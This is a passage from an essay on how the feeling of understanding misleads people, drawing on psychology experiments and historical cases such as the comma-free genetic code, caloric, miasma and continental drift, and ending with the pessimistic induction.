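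A group of 81 adults without training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). Their average ratings were roughly:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanations | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bad explanations | −0.7 | 0.2 |

The brain scans hardly affected the ratings of good explanations but made bad ones much more satisfying. People still preferred the good explanations, but by about 0.7 points instead of about 1.6.

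Twenty-two students in a college cognitive neuroscience course made much the same mistake, even at the end of the semester. But forty-eight experts, who had or were pursuing advanced degrees in the field, rated bad explanations about equally with and without the neuroscience, and they liked good explanations less when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

Later studies support the effect. Explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and people find longer explanations more satisfying. But when Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins separated the two factors in 2015, with 322 participants, each independently made explanations more satisfying. In a second study, 255 people saw a good and a bad explanation together. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Other researchers have replicated the main result, and Elizabeth Bennett and Peter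 McLaughlin confirmed it in a 2024 meta-analysis of dozens of experiments. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that pictures of brains also made scientific claims more believable, but Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) found almost no effect in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people.

The same effect appears outside neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) took findings from physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, psychology and social science, and added irrelevant information from a more basic level to explanations of them, such as chemistry for a finding in biology or psychology for one in social science. People found the explanations more satisfying with the added information, so a reference to smaller parts or more fundamental processes seems to be enough. More recent experiments found that people also rate defective explanations more highly when they contain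 jargon, apparently because they assume that the unfamiliar term fills the gap. Asking them follow-up questions, or having them write an explanation themselves, reduced the effect of jargon.

The bad explanations in Weisberg's experiment were circular, like Lipton's opium example, but not false. The ratings therefore show whether the feeling of understanding tracks how well an explanation explains, rather than whether the explanation is true. The feeling did help people tell good explanations from circular ones, though less so when the explanation had an impressive but irrelevant feature. A real scientific theory may have many such features.

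### Simplicity and detail

People often judge a simple explanation to be more probable, though whether it is depends on the case. Tania Lombrozo (2007) asked people to diagnose aliens that had two symptoms. Either one disease could have caused both symptoms, or two diseases could have caused one each. With no other information, people overwhelmingly chose the single disease, which is sensible if the diseases are all about equally common.

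Lombrozo then told people how common the diseases were. For illustration, suppose that each of the two diseases affects 10% of aliens, independently, and the single disease affects 0.5%. Among 10,000 aliens, about 100 would have both common diseases and 50 would have the rare one, so the two-disease explanation would be twice as likely. Even when the two-disease explanation was likelier, people needed disproportionately strong evidence before they preferred it, as if they had started out giving the simple one a higher probability. Preferring the simple explanation also distorted people's memory of the evidence against it. Those who chose it when it was unlikely tended to overestimate afterward how common its disease was.

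Lombrozo's participants did accept the complex explanation when the probabilities clearly favored it. In two later experiments that compared children with adults, the children preferred one cause to two but also considered probability, while the adults went by probability alone.

People appear to make the opposite mistake in Tversky and Kahneman's (1983) Linda experiment. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The experiment asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, by the conjunction rule, but 85% chose it.

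Another of their experiments is closer to explanation. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The suspension seemed more than three times as likely when the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for it.

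Wording also affects how often people make this error. In a question about a health survey, 65% of people broke the conjunction rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 people fit each description. Some psychologists argue that people who get the Linda question wrong interpret "probable" as something like "plausible", or take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This is a reasonable objection to calling the participants irrational, but it doesn't explain the forecasters' answers as easily, because no forecaster saw both versions.

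People can prefer both simple explanations and the longer story about Linda if they are judging how well a story accounts for what they know. Adding a second disease explains nothing more about the alien, but adding feminism connects Linda to her description, which banking alone does not. In both cases people choose what Lipton would call the lovelier explanation and treat it as the likelier one.

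### How explaining something makes people believe it

The participants so far mostly judged explanations supplied by someone else. Scientists also produce their own, and producing an explanation can itself increase belief. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain an event from later in the patient's life, such as a suicide. The researchers then revealed that they had invented the event and did not know what had become of the patient. People who had explained the event still considered it more likely than people who had not. This was true even of those who had known from the start that the event was hypothetical.

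Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) applied the same idea to a general theory. Participants read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. Some read that the successful one liked taking risks, and others that he was cautious. The experimenters then told everyone that the cases were fictitious, but people continued to believe in the relationship they had read about, an effect called belief perseverance. Two cases would have been weak evidence even if they had been real. In a second experiment, writing an explanation of the relationship made the effect stronger. It is equally easy to explain why a bold or a careful firefighter would do well, and once people had an explanation, their belief no longer depended on the cases that had suggested it.

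Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that people who explain or imagine how a hypothesis could be true have to assume temporarily that it is. They interpret the evidence in light of that assumption, and the interpretation lasts after they drop the assumption. If so, explaining the opposite should counteract this. Anderson and Elizabeth Sechler found in 1986 that asking people to explain a hypothetical relationship made them believe it more, and that then asking them to explain the reverse removed the effect.

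Explanations may have this power partly because people don't clearly separate them from evidence. *How do People Know?*, a review of research on how people justify claims, notes that young children have difficulty distinguishing an explanation of why a claim makes sense from evidence that it is true, and that few adults fully understand the strengths and weaknesses of each.

Hindsight has a similar effect, because someone who knows how things turned out can build an explanation that leads there. In an experiment Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned no outcome, and others learned one of four, such as a British victory or a stalemate. Each group that learned an outcome thought it had been more likely than the group that learned none did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Which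 facts in the passage people considered important also depended on the outcome they had learned.

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found the same thing with scientific results. They described experiments to people and asked how likely a first result was to recur in later trials. People who learned that a result had occurred thought it more likely to recur than people who only considered it as a possibility. The difference shrank when people were asked to think about why the experiment might have come out differently. Explaining a result after seeing it can therefore make the result look more secure than it is.

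### Trout's argument and the case for the feeling

Trout argues that the sense of understanding comes largely from two biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Overconfidence makes people feel sure of wrong answers as well as right ones. Hindsight makes an event seem inevitable, so whatever explanation people have seems to account for it, even if it is wrong. An unexplained event also makes people uneasy, and a unified story relieves the unease whether or not it is true.

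Trout illustrates the problem of hindsight with an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. After a plane crash, investigators who study the cockpit transcript may find that the crew was tired, the weather was bad and someone misunderstood a message. Together these make a convincing explanation, but all three are also common on flights that land safely, so knowing them would do little to help predict the next crash. According to Trout, people who explain something after the fact connect many events in one way and forget that they could have connected them in others.

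He also argues that people can have knowledge without the feeling. In experiments on speech, people identified words faster and more accurately when they had heard the speaker's voice earlier, although they didn't know they had been learning voices. A scientist might likewise know that a law applies to a case and use it correctly without feeling that they understand.

Ylikoski points out that Trout relies on a general bias toward overconfidence, and that some psychologists dispute that this bias exists, partly because the measured bias can depend on how researchers choose the questions. Keil's experiments avoid this problem because they find a specific error about explanations and don't depend on a general bias. But Keil and Ylikoski draw a milder conclusion than Trout does, that the feeling is fallible but can still be a useful signal that one knows enough to stop searching and act.

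Another weakness in Trout's argument is that the feeling of understanding can still be informative when overconfidence and hindsight make it too strong, as it was in the study of causes of death. A bathroom scale that adds five kilograms to every reading still shows correctly which of two people is heavier.

In *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that the pleasure of explaining evolved to make people build theories, much as sexual pleasure evolved to make them reproduce. Her argument gives a reason to expect some connection between the pleasure and truth, because people driven to find the causes of things would, on the whole, have ended up with more accurate ideas about the world. The comparison also allows for satisfying explanations that are false, since most sex doesn't lead to a baby. But evolution could have favored the pleasure because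 it made people investigate more, even if true explanations felt no better than false ones. And what helped people understand animals, tools and each other may not help them judge theories about atoms.

In five studies, Emily Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) found that people were more satisfied with explanations from which they thought they had learned something useful, and that more satisfied people were more curious about related questions. So the feeling encourages inquiry at least sometimes, though Trout feared it would stop people inquiring. But the studies found only weak evidence that satisfaction was linked to what people had actually learned, as measured by multiple-choice questions or by asking them to recall the explanation. People also liked irrelevant lower-level science because they wrongly believed they were learning from it.

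The best evidence that the feeling can track truth comes from studies of word problems and other puzzles with a single correct answer. Solutions that come with a sudden "aha" feeling are right more often than solutions that people reach step by step. But the feeling can also make people more confident in a claim it has no bearing on. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) gave people claims with one scrambled word, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People who had an "aha" moment when they unscrambled the word were more inclined to think the claim true, although solving an anagram is no evidence about metals. People solving a puzzle can immediately check whether their answer fits the constraints, but even when a scientific explanation fits everything its author knows, some of the relevant facts may not come to light for decades.

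### Whether the results apply to scientists

Ylikoski gives four reasons to expect the illusion of depth in science. Scientists use the same mental abilities as everyone else. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but hardly any for presenting explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Participants in Keil's experiments could compare their answers with an expert's, but scientists at the frontier have no correct explanation to compare theirs with. Because scientists divide up the work, each has to judge how well people in other specialties understand their subjects, which the feeling of understanding can't reveal. He presents these as hypotheses and cites no experiment on working scientists.

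A few experiments test people with advanced training, and the training helps in some but not others. The experts in Weisberg's study resisted irrelevant neuroscience. But when Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements about Linda in a longer list, 85% of a group of Stanford doctoral students in decision science broke the conjunction rule. In a version that made the relation between the statements easier to see, 36% of graduate students in the social sciences made the same mistake.

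Matthew Fisher and Keil (2016) found that expertise can even bring the illusion back. More educated people judged fairly accurately how well they could explain familiar topics, but they overestimated how well they could explain the subject they had studied in college because they didn't realize how much they had forgotten. These participants were mostly graduates, not active researchers who use the knowledge every day.

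Deborah Kelemen and colleagues (2013) asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations that wrongly give natural things a purpose, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted fewer of these than undergraduates or other members of the public did, but they accepted more when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. Scholars in the humanities did about as well as the scientists, so the advantage may come from education in general. Scientists don't normally judge theories in a few seconds, so the slower judgments are a better guide to how they work.

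The evidence on scientists' own research is mainly arguments and examples. *The Flatland Fallacy* attributes psychologists' preference for explanations with too few variables partly to misleading feelings of understanding. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) go further in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, arguing that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. They think that a satisfying explanation is especially likely to mislead because it gives scientists less reason to look deeper, and that a model that predicts well has the same effect.

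One of their examples is Isaac Newton. In the 1690s someone asked him which was most likely: at least one six in 6 throws of a die, at least two in 12, or at least three in 18. The chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%, and Newton correctly calculated that the first is most likely. He then added an explanation in words. Anyone who judged the explanation by the answer would have accepted it, but it was wrong and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

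Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replied that every explanation is incomplete, because the world is too complex for anyone to know all the causes of anything. Scientists are under an illusion only if they think their explanations are complete, and he argues that those who treat every explanation as provisional need not make that mistake. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and planned analyses before they see the data. Preregistration also limits hindsight bias, since researchers can't claim afterward to have expected a result that contradicts their written prediction.

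Science may not need scientists to judge accurately how well they understand things. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, observes that scientists' understanding may be nearly as patchy as everyone else's, and that science works anyway because scientists have learned to rely on what other people know. A chemist can use an instrument without understanding its electronics, and a rival who finds an explanation unsatisfying has a motive to test it. But if an explanation satisfies nearly everyone in the field, as the stress theory of stomach ulcers did before researchers discovered a bacterial cause in 1982, few people have a reason to look for errors.

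## Case histories of convincing theories that failed and of ones that held

In the late 1950s, a beautiful but wrong explanation of the genetic code charmed many of the few people working on the problem. Some of them wrote down what they thought of it before anyone knew the answer, which makes it a good first case.

### The comma-free code

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. After James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists wanted to know how a sequence of only four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, could specify a sequence of twenty kinds of amino acid. Four bases make only 16 pairs, which is too few, and 64 triplets, which seemed too many. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, the physicist George Gamow thought DNA had twenty different cavities along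 its length, one for each amino acid, but DNA doesn't specify amino acids that way.

Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) took up a second puzzle in *Comma-less Codes*, a note they circulated privately a year before publishing the idea. Genes have no spaces or commas, so a cell could read GACCUG as GAC, CUG, or it could start one letter late and read ACC. They suggested that only some triplets make "sense", meaning they stand for an amino acid, and that the rest are nonsense. If the sense triplets were the right ones, every out-of-step reading of any message would give nonsense, so the cell could make sense of the message only by starting at the correct letter.

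The number of triplets that can make sense under this rule has a limit:

1. Four of the 64 triplets repeat a single letter. If AAA made sense, two in a row would give AAAAAA, which also reads AAA out of step. That excludes all four and leaves 60.
2. The 60 fall into 20 groups of three, each made by rotating the same letters, such as GAC, ACG and CGA. If GAC makes sense, then GACGAC contains ACG and CGA out of step, so both must be nonsense. Each group can supply only one sense triplet.
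3. At most 20 triplets can therefore make sense, which is the number of amino acids.

A limit of this kind isn't always reachable. For two-letter words the same reasoning gives six, but the best possible code has five. For triplets, Crick and colleagues found a set that reaches 20. With the four letters ranked in any order, the set contains every triplet whose middle letter ranks above the first and at least as high as the last. Exactly 20 triplets satisfy this rule, and no out-of-step reading does. A reading that is one letter out of step begins with the middle and last letters of a triplet in the set, so its middle letter can't rank above its first. A reading that is two letters out of step ends with the first two letters of a triplet in the set, so its last letter ranks above its middle one.

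The number 20 came from a requirement that had nothing to do with amino acids. Crick's colleague Sydney Brenner told Goldstein that "20 became the magic number", and that people assumed any theory that produced it had to have something in it (*On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*, 2018). Hayes recalls in *Ode to the Code* (2004) that the mathematics was so beautiful that it was hard to believe nature hadn't used it.

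Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei at the US National Institutes of Health ran the test in 1961. They broke open bacteria to make an extract that could still build proteins, then added artificial RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to the place where cells make protein. In one version, every base was uracil, or U. They used a radioactive form of the amino acid phenylalanine to track how much of it ended up in protein. *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli upon Naturally Occurring* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961) reported 44 units of radioactivity in the protein without the all-U RNA and 39,800 with it. None of the other artificial RNAs they tried had this effect on phenylalanine, and the all-U RNA had little effect on 17 other amino acids.

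An all-U chain contains only the triplet UUU, which can't stand for an amino acid in a comma-free code. Nirenberg and Matthaei's result contradicted the theory even though they hadn't shown that the code uses triplets. A run of one letter reads the same from any starting point, so a comma-free code can't use repeats of a single letter as words of any length above one, and one-letter words could specify only four amino acids. In a note added just before publication, they reported that an all-C chain put the amino acid proline into protein, so CCC, another triplet that the theory ruled out, also seemed to code for an amino acid.

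That same year Crick, Brenner and colleagues found evidence that the cell starts at one end and counts off bases in threes, an idea the 1956 note had raised and set aside. Crick described the work in his Nobel lecture, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?* They studied mutations that seemed to add a base to a gene in a virus. One or two such mutations made the gene useless, but three, suitably chosen, restored some of its activity, as expected if the third put the reading back in step. Nonsense triplets also seemed to be rare. A comma-free code has 44 of them, and Brenner explained in an interview, Web of Stories' *Sense and nonsense*, that with that many, mutations should easily destroy a message's meaning. Of the 64 triplets, 61 turned out to specify amino acids, and the other three mark the end of a protein.

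The comma-free code's match with 20 was weak evidence because theorists knew the target in advance and could choose among many schemes. The code had no adjustable quantity, so by the reasoning that favored general relativity over its rivals, an exact match should have been strong evidence. But if theorists try 30 wrong schemes, each with a 1 in 30 chance of giving 20 by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Gamow's cavities had already given 20, and Hayes describes a later proposal, about messages that read the same in both directions, that also gives 20.

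The real code looked untidy by comparison, since most amino acids have several triplets. But those triplets tend to be similar, so a copying error often leaves the amino acid unchanged or swaps it for one with similar properties. When Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the real code with a million random ones, allowing for the fact that some errors are more common than others, only one random code tolerated errors better. Theorists had been looking for the wrong kind of elegance. (Or perhaps this is another satisfying number. The comparison judged amino acids by how they interact with water. In an earlier study that judged them by electric charge, 56% of random codes did better than the real one.)

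Some of the theory survived. The code does use triplets that don't overlap, though this was an assumption of the comma-free scheme, not a discovery. *A role for circular code properties in translation* describes circular codes, which are similar to comma-free codes but less strict. Researchers found them in real genes about forty years after Crick's proposal, and they could help a cell keep its place when reading a gene. In a 1993 interview, Web of Stories' *How we came to write the genetic code*, Crick called the theoretical work "partly a waste of time but not totally so".

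### Vortex atoms

Nineteenth-century chemists needed atoms that never wore out, and mostly assumed that atoms were perfectly hard. In his 1867 paper *On Vortex Atoms*, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called this a "monstrous assumption". He proposed instead that atoms were ring-shaped vortices, like smoke rings, in a frictionless fluid that filled all of space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that a vortex in such a fluid can never start or stop, so these rings would last forever.

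This explained why atoms are permanent instead of assuming it. It also suggested why there are different elements, since rings can be linked or knotted, and no motion of the fluid could turn one kind of knot into another. Thomson thought that the rings' vibrations might produce the colors of light each element gives off, and that a sodium atom was probably two linked rings. James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theorist of electricity and magnetism, wrote that the vortex ring "satisfies more of the conditions than any atom hitherto imagined" (quoted in Bordoni, *Beyond Electromagnetic and Mechanical World views*). *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (Falconer, 2019) describes two decades of vigorous work on vortices, mainly by British physicists and mathematicians. The historian Helge Kragh titled his account *The Vortex Atom: A Victorian Theory of Everything* (2002).

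No single experiment refuted the vortex atom theory. Its equations were too hard to solve for the weight or spectrum of any actual element, Thomson couldn't prove that the vortex rings were stable, and as Bordoni notes, the model couldn't account for electricity. Thomson gave it up in the 1890s. The discoveries of the electron in 1897 and the atomic nucleus in 1911 then led physicists to quite different models.

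The theory explained the elements much less well than it seemed to. *Topological defects and other properties of multicomponent superconductors* (2022) quotes Thomson's remark that the variety of knotted atoms was "infinitely more than sufficient" to account for the known elements. He meant this as a strength, but a theory with unlimited knots could have accommodated ten elements or ten thousand, so the existence of the seventy or so that chemists knew hardly made it more probable.

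The mathematics outlasted the theory. Thomson's friend Peter Guthrie Tait drew up tables of knots, hoping to match them to elements, and *Introduction to Quantum Matter* (2011) credits those tables with starting a branch of mathematics that still flourishes. Some of Tait's guesses about knots went unproved for about a century.

### Caloric

The caloric theory made a much better prediction than the vortex atom theory did. It treated heat as a weightless fluid, called caloric, that could not be created or destroyed and whose particles repelled each other but were attracted to ordinary matter. The theory explained why things expand when heated (the fluid pushes their particles apart), why heat flows from hot to cold, and why melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer (the fluid combines with the ice and no longer affects a thermometer). Antoine Lavoisier, who had done more than anyone to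 discredit the phlogiston theory, included caloric in his 1789 list of chemical elements.

Its best-known success concerned the speed of sound. Newton had calculated the speed from the pressure of air, P, and its density, ρ:

v = √(P/ρ)

For air at 0°C, this gives about 280 meters per second. The true speed is about 331, so Newton's figure is 15% too low. Newton tried to make up the difference with guesses about the size of air particles and the vapor in the air.

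Pierre-Simon Laplace found the real mistake. A sound wave squeezes the air as it passes, and squeezing air heats it. In terms of the caloric theory, compression forces hidden caloric out into the open. Newton had in effect assumed that this heat escapes at once, but the wave passes too quickly for that. The trapped heat raises the pressure further, which makes the air stiffer and the sound faster. In 1816 Laplace published the corrected formula:

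v = √(γP/ρ)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air it is about 1.4, so the predicted speed rises by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, from 280 to 331 metres per second. Physicists still use the formula.

The caloric theory held that heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. In 1798 Count Rumford, who supervised the boring of cannon in Munich, reported that friction from a blunt drill would boil water for as long as the horses kept turning it. The supply of heat seemed endless, which was strange for a substance that nobody could create. Defenders of caloric could reply that the drill was squeezing it out of the metal. James Joule's experiments of the 1840s were harder for them to explain. He stirred water with paddles driven by falling weights and found that a given amount of work always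 produced the same amount of heat, which suggested that work turns into heat and that heat is therefore not a conserved substance.

Judged by its central claims, caloric theory was wrong, and the philosopher Larry Laudan put it on his well-known list of successful but false theories. But Laplace's formula worked because compression heats air faster than the heat can escape, which is true whatever heat is. The engineer Sadi Carnot also relied on caloric, which he pictured falling from hot to cold like water over a mill wheel, when he proved that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it runs between. Later physicists kept his result and rebuilt the proof without caloric.

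### Miasma

The theory that foul air caused disease also got a good deal right. Epidemics were worst in crowded, filthy districts, which smelled terrible. Clearing away sewage saved lives, as the theory implied it would.

Statistics also supported the miasma theory, which held that foul air caused cholera. After the London epidemic of 1849, the statistician William Farr compared districts by height above the Thames. Deaths fell from about 100 per 10,000 people in the lowest districts to fewer than 10 in the highest, and a simple formula fitted the decline closely. This pattern fit the theory, since foul air should be thickest near the river.

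But low-lying districts also tended to have dirtier water. In 1854 the physician John Snow found a way to separate the two possible causes. In parts of south London, two water companies had laid pipes down the same streets, so their customers breathed the same air. One company drew water from a stretch of the Thames full of the city's sewage, and the other had recently moved its intake upstream. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second.

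Many doctors remained unconvinced because their own theory fitted Farr's figures and Snow couldn't show them what was in the water. Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883 and 1884. By then London had built new sewers, largely to get rid of the smell, and these had protected people by carrying sewage away from the drinking water. The city's last serious outbreak, in 1866, struck an eastern district that the sewers didn't yet fully serve.

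The miasma theory led to good advice where bad smells and infection occurred together, but following it could kill people where they didn't. In the late 1840s, reformers tried to remove miasma from the streets by flushing cesspools and sewers into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank.

### Satisfying theories that held up

The double helix is a fair comparison with the comma-free code, since Crick had proposed it with Watson only a few years earlier and it was at least as pleasing. DNA consists of two strands, and each base on one pairs with a particular base on the other, A with T and G with C, so either strand can serve as a pattern for making the other. Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* quotes Watson and Crick's remark that the pairing "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism".

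In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested the proposed mechanism, in which each new DNA molecule contains one old strand and one new one. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, moved them to the ordinary form, and compared the density of their DNA by spinning it in a dense solution. As the mechanism predicted, all the DNA was of intermediate density after one generation, and half was intermediate and half light after two.

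The double helix and the comma-free code gave some of the same people the same sort of pleasure. It is easy to say in hindsight that the double helix deserved more trust, because it had to fit X-ray measurements, the known chemistry of the bases, and the finding that DNA contains equal amounts of A and T and of G and C, while the comma-free code had to fit only one number.

In a 1993 interview, *Elegance and beauty in scientific theories*, Crick suggested that beauty is probably a good guide in basic physics but a worse one in most of biology, because evolution produces very complicated things. He thought DNA looks simple because it dates from near the origin of life, when things had to be simple. But only the basic idea is beautiful. The machinery that copies DNA, which Crick called "baroque", makes short pieces of RNA, cuts them out again and fills the gaps. The genetic code is also very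 old, however, so his rule wouldn't obviously have given anyone reason to doubt the comma-free version.

Natural selection also satisfied many people quickly. Thomas Huxley, who became its best-known defender, recalled thinking how stupid he had been not to think of it. Living things vary, they pass on some of their variations, and more are born than can survive, so useful variations spread. Each step is easy to check, and together they explain, without a designer, why living things look designed.

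Yet for decades natural selection seemed to be in trouble. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that if offspring are a blend of their parents, as most people assumed, a useful new trait would be halved in each generation. After ten generations, less than 0.1% of it would be left. Thomson, who also proposed the vortex atoms, argued from the rate at which the Earth cools that it was too young for Darwin's slow process. Around 1900 many biologists accepted evolution but doubted that selection was its main cause, so someone counting failed theories then might reasonably have included it. Biologists later established that parents pass on genes whole instead of blending them, and measurements of radioactivity in rocks showed that the Earth is billions of years old.

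### Unsatisfying theories that held up

Newton's theory of gravity had a rival that made more intuitive sense. René Descartes had proposed that a vast whirlpool of invisible matter carried the planets around the Sun, pushing them as objects push one another in everyday life. The whirlpool also explained why all the planets orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, which Newton's law by itself does not. Newton proposed a force that reached across empty space by no known means. Gottfried Leibniz thought this would be a perpetual miracle, and Newton himself, in a letter of 1693, called the idea of matter acting at a distance with nothing in between "so great an absurdity".

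Newton's theory of gravity won because its predictions were right. It implied that the Earth bulges at the equator, and French expeditions in the 1730s and 1740s confirmed this by measuring the length of a degree of latitude in Lapland and near the equator. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut used the theory to predict when Halley's comet would next pass closest to the Sun, and he was off by about a month.

The critics were partly right, however. General relativity later removed the instantaneous action at a distance that they had found absurd. Their dissatisfaction was a poor reason to reject the equations, but it was a fairly good sign that the physical explanation behind them was incomplete.

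Quantum mechanics has been unsatisfying for longer. When Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in small packets, or quanta, he regarded them as a mathematical convenience. *Throwing the book at bad ideas* (Ball, 2015) defends the physicists who doubted that quanta were real, on the grounds that the idea undermined a very successful physics without a compelling reason and had no widely accepted evidence before Einstein's work on the heat capacity of solids in 1907. The full theory, developed in the 1920s, generally gives only the probabilities of results, and Einstein never accepted that such a theory could be complete. In 1964, a year before he won a Nobel Prize for his work on the quantum theory of light and matter, Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

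Einstein hoped that quantum mechanics would be replaced by a theory in which particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and no influence travels faster than light. In 1964 John Bell proved that any such theory limits how closely measurements on two separated particles can be related. In the usual test, the correlation score can be at most 2 in such a theory, while quantum mechanics allows up to about 2.83. Alain Aspect's group in France measured about 2.70 in 1982, and experiments in 2015 closed the main remaining loopholes. Quantum mechanics has passed every test so far, even though its own experts don't feel they understand it.

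### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. The same fossils turn up on both sides of the Atlantic, including *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile that could hardly have crossed an ocean. Traces of ancient ice sheets in South America, Africa, India and Australia make sense if those lands once lay together near the South Pole. Most geologists instead explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. But continental rock is lighter than the rock of the ocean floor, so a land bridge should not have sunk.

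Wegener had no good explanation for what moved the continents. He suggested the tidal pull of the Moon and Sun and a weak push toward the equator from the Earth's rotation. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too small and that continents couldn't plow through the solid ocean floor. Jeffreys was right on both points. Wegener also claimed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by meters a year, when the true rate is about two centimeters.

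Geologists came to accept continental drift in the 1960s. New ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward on both sides. As it cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that the floor should therefore carry magnetic stripes, in matching patterns on either side of a ridge, and surveys soon found them. The continents ride on plates that include the ocean floor, so they don't have to plow through it.

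Geologists had reason to doubt continental drift, since the proposed mechanism was impossible and the lack of a workable one made drift less probable. But those who rejected it on that ground treated the lack of a known mechanism as near proof that the continents hadn't moved. Doctors who believed in miasma made roughly the opposite mistake by accepting a mechanism that was false.

Whether continental drift counts as a satisfying theory depends on whom one asks. It satisfied Wegener and some geologists in the southern hemisphere, who had seen the matching rocks for themselves, but not Jeffreys.

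### Why the cases don't give a rate

The table sorts the cases by how they struck most experts at the time and by what became of them. The example in the bottom right corner, the Titius–Bode law, comes from a list of false theories with successful predictions that the philosopher Peter Vickers compiled and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. The law is an eighteenth-century rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, and it came with no reason why it should be true. It worked for Uranus, giving 19.6 times the Earth's distance when the real figure is 19.2, but for Neptune it gave 38.8 when the real figure is 30.1.

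| | Upheld | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | Natural selection, the double helix | The comma-free code, vortex atoms, caloric, miasma |
| Unsatisfying | Newton's gravity (as a law), quantum mechanics, continental drift | The Titius–Bode law |

Four of the six satisfying theories failed (67%), compared with one of the four unsatisfying ones (25%). These rates don't show that most satisfying theories fail, or that they fail more often than unsatisfying ones, because nobody chose the ten theories at random. People retell the failures of beautiful theories and the successes of ideas that experts found absurd because both are surprising and carry a lesson. They don't retell dull ideas that came to nothing, though old journals must contain thousands of them, and even the Titius–Bode law is famous only because it worked for a while.

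A little selective retelling could produce the table's percentages even if satisfying and unsatisfying theories failed equally often. Suppose there were 200 past theories of each kind, and half of each failed. Writers retell 20% of the satisfying failures, 10% of the satisfying successes, 9% of the unsatisfying successes and 3% of the unsatisfying failures. Readers then hear of 30 satisfying theories, of which 20 failed (67%), and 12 unsatisfying ones, of which 3 failed (25%). These are the same percentages as in the table.

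A similar selection affects which skeptics are remembered. Ball observes that we love to deride those who dismissed an idea that proved right, even when they had good grounds. Hardly anyone remembers the skeptics whose doubts were borne out.

Retelling can also make scientists look more confident than they were. In Edge's essay, Crick and his coauthors conclude that nature "had been forced" to use only twenty amino acids. Their 1956 note ends by calling it conceivable that the result had some biological importance and adds that "in any case it makes a nice problem". By 1958, Goldstein reports, Crick was writing that the idea might be "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter" and that he couldn't tell which. The best-known beautiful mistake in molecular biology is therefore poor evidence for the overconfidence claim, at least in Crick's case.

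Estimating how often convincing theories are overturned would require a sample chosen without regard to how the theories turned out, such as every explanation in a set of textbooks from a given year.

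## The argument from abandoned theories to present ones

Even without such a sample, philosophers have argued that because many successful theories of the past were false, present ones probably are too. They now call this argument the pessimistic induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leo Tolstoy made it in 1893. He argued that later generations would regard some of his century's science much as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism, because nobody had a right to suppose that his own century was an exception.

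The argument challenges scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true. Realists rely mainly on the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam stated in 1975. It holds that the success of science would be a miracle if our theories weren't at least roughly true.

### Laudan's list

The standard version of the pessimistic argument comes from Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). It lists twelve theories that were once successful, although we now believe that some of the main things they described don't exist:

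- the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy
- the humoral theory of medicine, which traced illness to an imbalance of bodily fluids
- the effluvial theory of static electricity, in which rubbed objects give off a subtle vapor
- catastrophist geology, with its worldwide flood
- phlogiston chemistry
- caloric
- the rival view that heat is a kind of vibration
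- vital forces, which were supposed to set living bodies apart from dead matter
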